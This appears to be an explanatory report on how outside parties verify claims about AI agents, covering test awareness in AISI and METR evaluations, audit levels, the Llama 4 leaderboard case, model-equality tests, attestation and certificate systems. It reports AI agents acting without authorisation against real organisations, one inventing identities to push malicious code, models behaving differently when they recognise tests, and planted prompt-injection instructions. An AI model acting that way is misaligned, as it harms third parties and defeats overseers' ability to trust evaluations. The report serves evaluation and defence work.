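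AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September tests of GPT-6 Astra. This awareness could bias the 29.2% attack rate in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better to make a good impression, which would make the rate too low, or attack more freely because it believes that nobody can get hurt, which would make it too high. AISI concluded that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

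Several other practices reduce the problem. An assessor can build its tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its internal coding tasks. The developer can monitor the model in actual use, where there is no test to recognise. It can also avoid training on the model's written reasoning, since penalising suspicious thoughts may only teach the model to stop writing them down. METR gives OpenAI credit for avoiding such training and for extensively monitoring its internal use of the model.

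METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It thinks traditional pre-release tests can't rule this out, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems. After its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also called for methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Until such methods exist, a report of no misbehaviour covers only what the test could detect, so a verifier should keep some checks of its own. The booking service's planted instruction in a fictional hotel listing is a useful example, because an agent would struggle to tell it from its normal work.

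### Tests that reached real companies

Assessors can also do harm through their own mistakes. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, because a misconfiguration had left an outside party's test environment connected to the internet. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had connected to the internet because of a similar error at Irregular, a testing contractor. AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it. AISI found that agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of an open-source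 project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) adds that misconfigured prompts had made the task harder in some runs and pushed the model towards breaking rules. A failure rate measured with a faulty prompt may not apply to an agent with a correct one. AISI published its account about a week after it discovered the incident, and a verifier should prefer assessors that report their errors this quickly.

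### Who may publish, who pays and who gets access

METR's report opens by stating that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. The two sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about safety. METR states that it did not change any conclusion or its tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

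The same arrangement applied to METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model. A right to block matters even if the company edits nothing, because readers see only the reports it allowed. Suppose an assessor completes ten evaluations, four of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those four. Readers will see two unfavourable reports out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%. An assessor could help by publishing a count of its evaluations, including those it could not report.

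AISI is funded by the government, so it doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it still depends on them for access. The Insider notes that it gets access to frontier models through voluntary agreements, which the companies could presumably end. Fortune (2026) reports that a European Union code of practice calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. This lowers the cost of a test but doesn't cover the evaluators' salaries.

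The most developed proposal for improving these arrangements comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor.

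AVERI has ties of its own, and most people who understand this work have some stake in it. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include AIUC and employees of leading AI companies. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani is one of the paper's many authors, as are several members of METR's staff. The paper lists these affiliations, and its argument for paying auditors from other sources would, if anything, count against AIUC's present business.

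Outside evaluators could see more if they worked inside the company whose model they test. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. But working inside the company adds little if evaluators can see only the model that customers will get. To address METR's worry about hidden misbehaviour, they would need to see records of how the company trained the model, how its own staff use it, and what went wrong. They would also need to be free to report problems without the company's approval.

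### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports. The levels apply to developers of frontier models and cover the company as well as its products.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
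| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training logs, records of past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models from the inside, training data, and major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also computing hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

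Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 in early 2027 at the earliest.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks closest to AAL-1. METR had access to the final model, its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value, so even some of the best public work on frontier models can't rule out deliberate deception by the developer. A verifier should be sceptical of a cheaper certificate that implies it can rule this out.

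The higher levels would be too expensive for most companies that sell agents. But many agents run on the same few models, so these companies could share the cost of auditing a model. If 200 agents used one model, a $1 million audit of it would come to $5,000 per agent. Each agent would still need its own, smaller test, because an agent built from safe parts is not always safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when an agent chains many steps together. Strong controls can also keep an agent safe even if its model is risky.

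Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one no longer holds, for example because the developer has loosened a filter or begun sending some users to a different model. For agent credentials, the issuer would name in advance the changes that trigger revocation. AAL-2 also requires auditors to check that the model they tested is the one customers get, and this check needs proof of which version was tested.

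### What a report must disclose

A credential is too short to hold all of this information, but it can link to a full report. Before it relies on a claim, a verifier should be able to find the following in that report:

1. the exact version of the agent and model, and the dates of the tests
2. the configuration, including instructions, tools, internet access, computing budget, and which safeguards were on
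3. the number of runs and the result, with a confidence interval
4. the definition of cheating, how often the assessor detected it, and the result under other scoring rules
5. any signs that the model recognised the test, and what the assessor did to make the test realistic
6. known faults in the test and incidents that occurred during it
7. what the assessor could not examine, and which statements it accepted from the company without checking
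8. who chose and paid the assessor, and who could edit or block the report
9. the changes that would make the result invalid.

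## When the tested model is not the released model: Llama 4 on LMArena

A buyer learns little from even a careful assessment if the assessor tested a different version from the one released. This happened in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta. LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, listed a version of Maverick second. The version that anyone could download came 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

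### How LMArena ranks models

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for comparing AI models.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each model's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is:

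P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Here *R* is a model's score. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. The score measures only what visitors prefer, so a friendly, well-formatted answer can win even if it is no more accurate.

### What Meta submitted and what it disclosed

Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, advertised Maverick "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Meta's own materials also described this version as "optimized for conversationality". Meta had therefore disclosed that it tested a special version, but it did not state that the result didn't apply to the freely available model, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Readers who saw Maverick's name and the score in one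 sentence could easily assume that the score applied to the freely available model.

The technology site TechCrunch was the first to report the difference between the two models, after finding it in Meta's fine print. Users also noticed it in the models' answers. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released model lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

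Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the uneven quality people saw came from services still adjusting their set-ups. That could explain why the released model did better on one service than on another, but not the gap on LMArena, where Meta had supplied a different model.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in them were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena corrected the scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. The Decoder also cautions that the gaps between models are often marginal, so a fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality.

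### What LMArena changed

In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also promised to update its rules. A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the leaderboard, had published rules that limited the leaderboard to publicly released models. Those rules seem to exclude the experimental version, although heise online notes that nothing specifically forbade testing a customised model.

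The site is now called Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, lets a developer launch a model on the site before its general release, under stricter conditions:

- The developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- The public gets access within two weeks of the score's publication.
- Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two versions turn out to differ, until it can test the released one.

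These rules would have covered Meta's case. However, the written confirmation is another claim that needs checking, and the policy doesn't specify how Arena checks it. The policy also lets the developer of a public model choose the system prompt for the test. Customers could then use a model that has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the tested one but runs on different instructions and gives different answers. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence about system prompts.

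### Twenty-seven private versions

Three weeks after the Llama 4 announcement, Singh and colleagues published an audit of the leaderboard covering 243 models and about two million contests. They found that developers could test several versions of a model under false names, see the scores, and publish only one. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025 alone, or 43 counting the leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

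Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of Cohere's experience submitting models.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about ±21 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the objection that a developer can raise its score through noise alone if it can choose the highest of several results.

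The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much Singh and colleagues let the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

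A rough calculation gives a figure closer to Arena's. With the margins that Singh and colleagues observed, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. That adds only about three wins per hundred contests, but it could move a model up several places where scores are close.

Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, so some of the gain from choosing among them would have been real. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true provided that they then release that model. Willison responds that letting developers withdraw low scores rewards them for gaming the leaderboard and hides how often their models do badly.

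Private tests also give a developer training data. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responds that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items graded by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

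Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena still lets developers test several versions privately. It now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

### How picking the best result inflates a claim

The same selection could affect a credential for the purchasing agent. Suppose its operator prepares several versions that each follow 2% of planted instructions. An assessor tests each one with 200 planted instructions, and the operator publishes only the best result.

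| Versions tested | Average failures in the best result | Published failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 27 | 0.7 | 0.3% | 2% |

With ten versions, the published failure rate averages about a third of the true rate, even though the assessor counted every failure correctly. There is a 16% chance that at least one of the ten versions passes with no failures.

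The remedy is to choose a version first and then test it again with new attacks. Luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so the expected result returns to four failures in 200. New votes correct an Arena score in the same way, as long as people are voting on the released model. An issuer should also state in the credential how many versions were tested, including any whose tests the operator abandoned.

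### Hashes of the weights and the configuration

A retest corrects for luck, but the booking service still needs to know that the agent it is dealing with is the one the assessor tested. The simplest method is to put a cryptographic digest of the model's weights in the credential, so anyone with the weights file can check that it matches.

If LMArena had published a digest of the experimental version's weights, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have computed its digest and found the mismatch on the first day. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a computer that reads a gigabyte a second would compute the digest in under 15 minutes.

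A hash of the weights does not cover everything that shapes an agent's behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, which a hash of the weights can identify, from the agent, a particular deployment with its own instructions and tools. A second hash can cover the written configuration without revealing it, but some changes to the agent would change neither hash.

| Change after the test | Weight digest | Configuration digest | Effect on behaviour |
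|---|---|---|---|
| The operator trains the model further | Changes | Same | Possibly large |
| The operator stores the weights less precisely to save money | Changes | Same | Often small |
| The operator rewrites the system prompt | Same | Changes | Possibly large |
| A supplier updates a tool at the same web address | Same | Same | Possibly large |
| The agent saves a planted instruction in its memory | Same | Same | Possibly large |

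Memory is particularly awkward to include in the digest because it changes with use, so the credential would stop matching after the agent's first conversation. The assessor could instead test the agent with an empty memory and certify only sessions that start that way.

Access to the file is still the larger problem. The booking service doesn't have it, and an operator that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't either.

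### Comparing a service's answers

When nobody can inspect the file, an auditor can compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for services that run well-known models for customers. Such a service might quietly use a cheaper or altered version. The test has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and as many from the service, with the same settings.
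3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. It counts the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or piece of a word.
4. The program calculates how much more the answers resemble others from their own source than those from the other source.
5. It checks whether chance could produce a difference that large.

The measure in the fourth step is called the maximum mean discrepancy. If *k* is the number of matching positions, *r* and *r*′ are answers from the reference, and *a* and *a*′ are answers from the service, then:

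distance = average *k*(*r*, *r*′) + average *k*(*a*, *a*′) − 2 × average *k*(*r*, *a*)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sources used the same model.

Last, the program can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes, at the usual 5% level, that the sources differ.

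With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, such as less precise weights or a hidden watermark. It was much less likely to detect one very mild reduction in precision. It detected further training more than half the time, even after a single short round on unrelated material. That is encouraging for cases like Meta's, where a developer has tuned a model for a particular audience.

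Gao and colleagues then audited commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The test flagged 11 of 31. If all 31 had been faithful to the original models, a test at the 5% level would have flagged one or two by chance, so most of the 11 were probably real differences. These differences don't prove dishonesty, because a provider may have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly. Still, some services differed more from the original than a completely different model would have.

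The booking service doesn't have a trusted copy of the purchasing agent, but the issuer could save the agent's answers on the day of the assessment and use them as the reference. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones to detect changes. At the 5% level, a weekly check would raise two or three false alarms a year even if the agent never changed, so the issuer should repeat the test before suspending a certificate. A confirmed difference would show only that the agent had changed, and the issuer would need a new safety test to find out whether it was worse.

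Later methods get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a reference model. The auditor uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the others. If the service runs the reference model, every rank should be equally common, so if its answers cluster near the top or bottom, it is probably running a different model.

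*DiFR* instead relies on the seed, the starting number for the random choices a model makes as it writes. An auditor who knows the seed can work out which token the reference model would have chosen at each step, allowing for small differences between computers. Each answer then gives the auditor much more information, but the provider has to cooperate.

All these tests are better at catching carelessness than fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that methods relying on text alone are weak against subtle substitutions and providers that try to avoid detection. A provider that recognises an audit can respond with the genuine model, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Access to token probabilities makes an audit stronger, but several large providers don't offer it.

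### Hardware attestation

A provider can give stronger evidence by running the model on a chip with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can then produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about what is running there:

1. The operator loads the model and the program that runs it into the protected area.
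2. The chip computes a digest of what the operator loaded.
3. The chip signs the digest with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digest with the one in the credential.

During the assessment, the protected area can hold both the test program and the model, so the attestation shows that this program produced this score from this model. Afterwards, the operator can run the same model on similar chips, and the booking service can check for the same digest at the start of each session.

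The attestation must also cover the session's encryption key. Otherwise, an operator could run the certified agent on one machine, forward its attestation, and answer from a cheaper model on another.

Cai and colleagues consider such hardware promising and think it reduces performance less than purely mathematical proofs do. But providers need suitable chips and have to choose to use them. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, since anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge attestations. The attestation covers only what is inside the protected area, which excludes hotel reviews the agent reads on the web and payment services it uses. Even a perfectly attested agent can therefore obey an instruction hidden in a review.

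### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove a test score while keeping the model's weights secret:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a digest: it reveals nothing useful about them, but prevents the developer from changing them later.
2. The developer runs the test on the model.
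3. Software translates the whole computation, including the scoring, into mathematical equations.
4. The developer generates a short proof that the committed weights satisfy those equations and give the stated score.
5. The verifier checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the test again.

The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or the developer's arithmetic. The main obstacle is the extra computation, which Cai and colleagues note is substantial for large language models, so for now a booking service shouldn't expect a proof with every answer from an agent.

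Even a free and instant proof would not show whether the test is a good one. It could confirm that the 0.785 in the sample agent credential is correct, but it would not make a test of planning and tool use relevant to prompt injection.

A proof also doesn't show how many other models the developer tried. A developer could test 27 versions and attach a valid proof to the highest score, even if that score was partly luck. To prevent this, an issuer could require developers to register each test in a public log before running it and to publish every result. The booking service would still need evidence, such as an attestation for the session, that the agent it is dealing with uses the committed weights.

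### Certificates for single actions

The booking service may not need to know how an agent behaves in general if it can check the specific action the agent wants to take. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach to an important action a proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails.

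The first step is to write the policy in formal logic. Software then turns the logic into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

| Logical statement | Arithmetic form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *x* equals *y* | (*x* − *y*)² | Zero only when they are equal |
| Both A and B | A + B | Zero only when both parts are zero |
| Either A or B | A × B | Zero when at least one part is zero |
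| *x* is within a range | 0 if it is, 1 if not | Zero only within the range |

Suppose a customer has approved two rooms, payable in euros (currency 1) or dollars (currency 2). If *n* is the number of rooms and *c* the currency, the policy becomes:

(*n* − 2)² + (*c* − 1)² × (*c* − 2)²

A request for two rooms in dollars gives 0 + 1 × 0, or 0, so it satisfies the policy. A request for three rooms in dollars gives 1 and fails. The agent proves that the expression is zero and can keep some of the data private. For example, the hotel could learn that the price is within the customer's budget without learning the budget.

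The policy must also require evidence of where such private data came from. The proof shows only that the booking is acceptable under some budget, which a hijacked agent could invent. Requiring the customer's digital signature on the budget prevents this.

A specification is feasible when its condition depends on definite facts available before the action, such as amounts, dates, recipients, permissions and approvals. Gabbay mentions agents that book flights, approve invoices and deploy code. A policy could require that an invoice match a signed order, or that code pass a named set of tests and have a reviewer's signature.

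Conditions that depend on meaning or judgement, such as whether a message is misleading or a hotel suits a family, are much harder to specify. "The agent was not influenced by a planted instruction" is equally hard, because nobody has a formula that separates improper influence from ordinary use of a review. Deletion of a passport number is also a poor candidate for proof, because the operator can prove that a program deleted one record but not that no other copy exists.

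Such a policy can still limit the damage from prompt injection. If every booking must match a separate request signed by the customer, a hidden instruction can't make the agent produce 40 false bookings, but it could steer the agent to a worse hotel that meets all the conditions.

Gabbay says that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the software that translates it has no errors. He has not yet measured the cost of producing the proofs, and a practical implementation is still in progress. Many useful checks don't need a certificate. For example, when the relevant facts aren't secret, the booking service can verify the customer's signature and compare the room count and price itself.

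## How software chooses its issuers: web certificates and agent directories

The booking service can check a customer's signature itself, but it has to rely on an issuer for a claim such as that an agent resists prompt injection. Its software has only seconds to decide, so somebody must choose the acceptable issuers beforehand and write them into a rule. Web browsers have applied such a rule since the 1990s, and several proposed directories of AI agents are partly based on it.

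### How browsers choose certificate authorities

When a traveller opens a hotel's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed file that links the site's domain name to a public key. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA). The browser accepts the certificate if its chain of signatures leads to a CA on a built-in list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain such a list.

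To stay on a list, a CA has to publish its procedures, undergo a yearly outside audit and report its mistakes in public. It must also follow minimum rules that CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum. The CA chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did, but browser makers don't rely on the audit alone. They question CAs in public about each reported mistake and can drop a CA whose answers don't satisfy them.

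For an ordinary certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. It usually gives the applicant a random value to publish on the site or in the domain's records, then looks for it there.

Any listed CA can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless CA endangers every website. If a list has 100 CAs, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year is about 63%. A long list of agent issuers would be riskier still, because operators of unsafe agents would look for the weakest issuer on it.

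### How Certificate Transparency works

Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to let outsiders see which certificates CAs issue. It works as follows:

1. The CA sends the certificate it plans to issue to several public logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the date and time. The receipt is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
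3. The CA attaches the receipts to the certificate, usually by including them in the file.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't come with enough valid receipts.
5. The log adds the certificate. It combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest covers the whole log. It signs and publishes that digest.
6. Monitors, which are programs that anyone can run, read the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates they didn't order. They also check that the log has only added entries and never changed or removed any.

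Because of the pairing in the fifth step, proving that an entry is in a log of *n* certificates requires the log to supply only about log₂ *n* digests, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

A CA can still issue a false certificate under this system. But to get browsers to accept it, the CA has to leave a public record that the domain's owner can find.

### Three certificate authorities that lost trust

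In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but didn't tell the public. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in record of Google's genuine keys. DigiNotar had passed its audits, although investigators later found that critical servers had no antivirus software. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs within days. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week, at the Dutch government's request, because many government sites used DigiNotar's certificates. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

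Google found the first Symantec problem in 2015, when the transparency logs showed a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't ordered. Symantec described it as an internal test. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more unauthorised certificates in the logs, and the investigation showed that Symantec had supervised its partner firms poorly. Yearly audits had not prevented either problem. Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Symantec had meanwhile sold its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert, which issued replacements.

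In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, although there was no known break-in. Entrust had repeatedly broken the CA rules and had been slow to revoke certificates with mistakes in them. Yearly audits had not stopped these failures, which browser makers and volunteers followed through public incident reports. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates with a log receipt dated no later than 11 November, so websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired. Chrome used the log's date because a CA can backdate its own certificates.

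The booking service could drop an agent issuer in the same way, by rejecting credentials issued after a cut-off date. This suits an issuer whose earlier work was probably sound. If the issuer had been signing credentials without testing the agents, its old credentials would be as doubtful as its new ones, and the service should reject all of them immediately. It could still let the affected agents book if they pay in advance.

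### Why a log cannot settle claims about behaviour

Google recognised Symantec's false certificate because it knew which certificates it had ordered. Nobody has a comparable record for checking claims about an agent's behaviour. If an issuer logs a credential stating that a purchasing agent resists prompt injection, the agent's operator may not know whether the claim is true, and has little reason to complain if it is false. A monitor would have to test the agent to check the claim.

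A log of behavioural credentials would still let operators find credentials that someone had issued in their agents' names without permission. Researchers could also compare an issuer's credentials with one another to find copied results, without waiting for a leak like the one at Delve.

Browser makers also have more power over issuers than a booking service does, because a CA that Chrome rejects loses most of its market, while an agent issuer can stay in business without one hotel website. Services that want similar influence would need a shared list of trusted issuers, or a large platform that maintains one for them.

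### Trust levels that describe authority

Some proposals would put a level in an agent's certificate so that software can check whether it meets a minimum. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes five levels in the certificate format that websites use. It is an individual draft with no endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

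| Level | Name | Examples of permitted actions | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Read, monitor | The agent has a certificate but no verified trust relationship |
| 1 | Registered | Search, summarise, notify | A platform has registered the agent, and someone has verified its identity |
| 2 | Verified | Send messages, create, update | The agent has passed further checks, such as sanctions screening |
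| 3 | Trusted | Pay, purchase, transfer | The owner has authorised such operations |
| 4 | Critical | Delete, deploy, make large payments | A person approves each operation |

The platform that manages the agent prepares the certificate request. The CA must verify that this platform acts for the owner and that the owner controls the domain named in the certificate. None of the levels requires a test of the agent's behaviour, and the CA need not check whether the agent can do what its list of capabilities implies.

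A purchasing agent needs level 3 simply because it makes payments. The level may help the booking service if the owner later denies authorising the agent to buy anything. It doesn't show whether the agent can resist prompt injection, and a hijacked agent with level 3 can do more damage than one with level 1. A rule that accepts "level 3 or above" therefore selects agents for their authority, even though the level is called "trusted".

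Software could also misread the capabilities field. An empty list means that the agent is unrestricted within its level, but a programmer might reasonably take it to mean that the agent can do nothing. Sharif recommends against empty lists in live systems.

The draft's illustrative certificate names CrossCert, a Korean CA, as its issuer. CrossCert was one of the Symantec partners in the 2017 case, which shows why a verifier needs to look up an issuer's record separately. Sharif likewise bars verifiers from accepting another organisation's trust levels unless they have explicitly decided to.

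### The Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) applies more of the browser system to agents. A registration authority checks that an operator controls a domain, issues a certificate for a numbered version of its agent, and records the registration in an append-only log. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intends to launch the service as an open standard.

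A verifier can check an agent at three tiers. For Bronze, it checks the website certificate. For Silver, it also compares that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records. For Gold, it also confirms that the registration is in the log. Each tier describes the checks the verifier ran, so a malicious agent with a proper registration can pass all of them.

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their design, the registration authority establishes who is behind an agent, while outside auditors assess how well the operator runs it. Separate "trust index" providers then combine this information with transaction records and disputes to produce a score. Any organisation may become a provider, and competing providers may score the same agent differently. An operator can raise part of the score through paperwork, such as publishing a description of the agent or getting a certificate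 that names its organisation. The paper leaves rules for accrediting the issuers of other claims to future work.

Verifying an agent's identity gives little protection against exaggerated claims about its abilities. Xu and colleagues cite a security analysis by Trustwave SpiderLabs in which a malicious agent could attract most of the available tasks by overstating its abilities, without faking its identity. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also distinguishes identity from trustworthiness in a new working group on agents. It adds that Entrust has started a programme on agent identity and authorisation, so verifiers may soon have to decide whether to accept Entrust in this role.

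### Listed issuers and the two-audit rule

Project NANDA, which includes researchers from MIT and several technology companies, leaves more of the decision to the verifier. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, propose an index with a short entry for each agent. The entry points to AgentFacts, a longer signed document about the agent's abilities, certifications and network addresses. A verifier can set three kinds of rule:

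- accept credentials only from listed authorities
- require at least two independent audits
- check the issuer's reputation score.

Raskar and colleagues largely leave how to calculate reputation scores to future work, so it is not yet clear who would set the scores or what evidence they would use. The list is also only as reliable as the verifier's reasons for including each authority.

The sample record, which uses invented data, describes a Salesforce translation agent with the certification level "verified", but Salesforce itself issued the certification. The record gives a performance score of 4.8 without a scale and dates the latest audit 17 days after the certification. A rule that looked only for the word "verified" would accept this record, so the software should also compare the issuer with the provider, and the audit date with the certification date.

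The two-audit rule can be very effective if the audits are independent. If each audit passes 10% of unsafe agents, two independent audits would both pass only 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If both auditors use the same tests and get the same results, 10% still pass.

Most pairs of audits would fall between these cases. If each audit passes a fraction *f* of unsafe agents and the correlation between their results is *r*, the fraction that passes both is:

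*f*² + *r* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

The same formula applies to safe agents. The table assumes that each audit passes 95% of them, as the rigorous issuer did in the earlier example. The last column shows how much passing two audits multiplies the odds that an agent is safe.

| Correlation | Unsafe agents that pass both | Safe agents that pass both | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, independent | 1% | 90% | 90 |
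| 0.5 | 5.5% | 93% | 17 |
| 1, identical results | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |

Two audits aren't independent just because different companies carried them out. Two audit firms could each examine a vendor for AIUC-1, but AIUC would supply the technical tests for both, so the service should count those tests once. Even different tests can miss the same weaknesses if the agent recognises them all as tests and behaves well. A group of verifiers could measure the overlap by giving both assessors the same 100 agents with known weaknesses. If each assessor passes ten of them, about one agent should pass both audits if the results are independent, and all ten should if the results are identical.

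Counting audits is also a poor substitute for checking their quality. In the earlier example, a pass from the lax issuer multiplied the odds by only 1.1, so it would take 24 independent passes of that quality to match one from the rigorous issuer.

The rule is also easy to exploit if operators can hide failed audits. An operator with an unsafe agent could try ten independent auditors and present any two passes. If each auditor has a 10% chance of passing the agent, the operator has about a 26% chance of getting at least two passes, compared with 1% if it had to name two auditors in advance. The verifier should therefore ask for every audit the operator began. A public log of assessments would make it easier to check that the list is complete.

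### Reputation scores on a public blockchain

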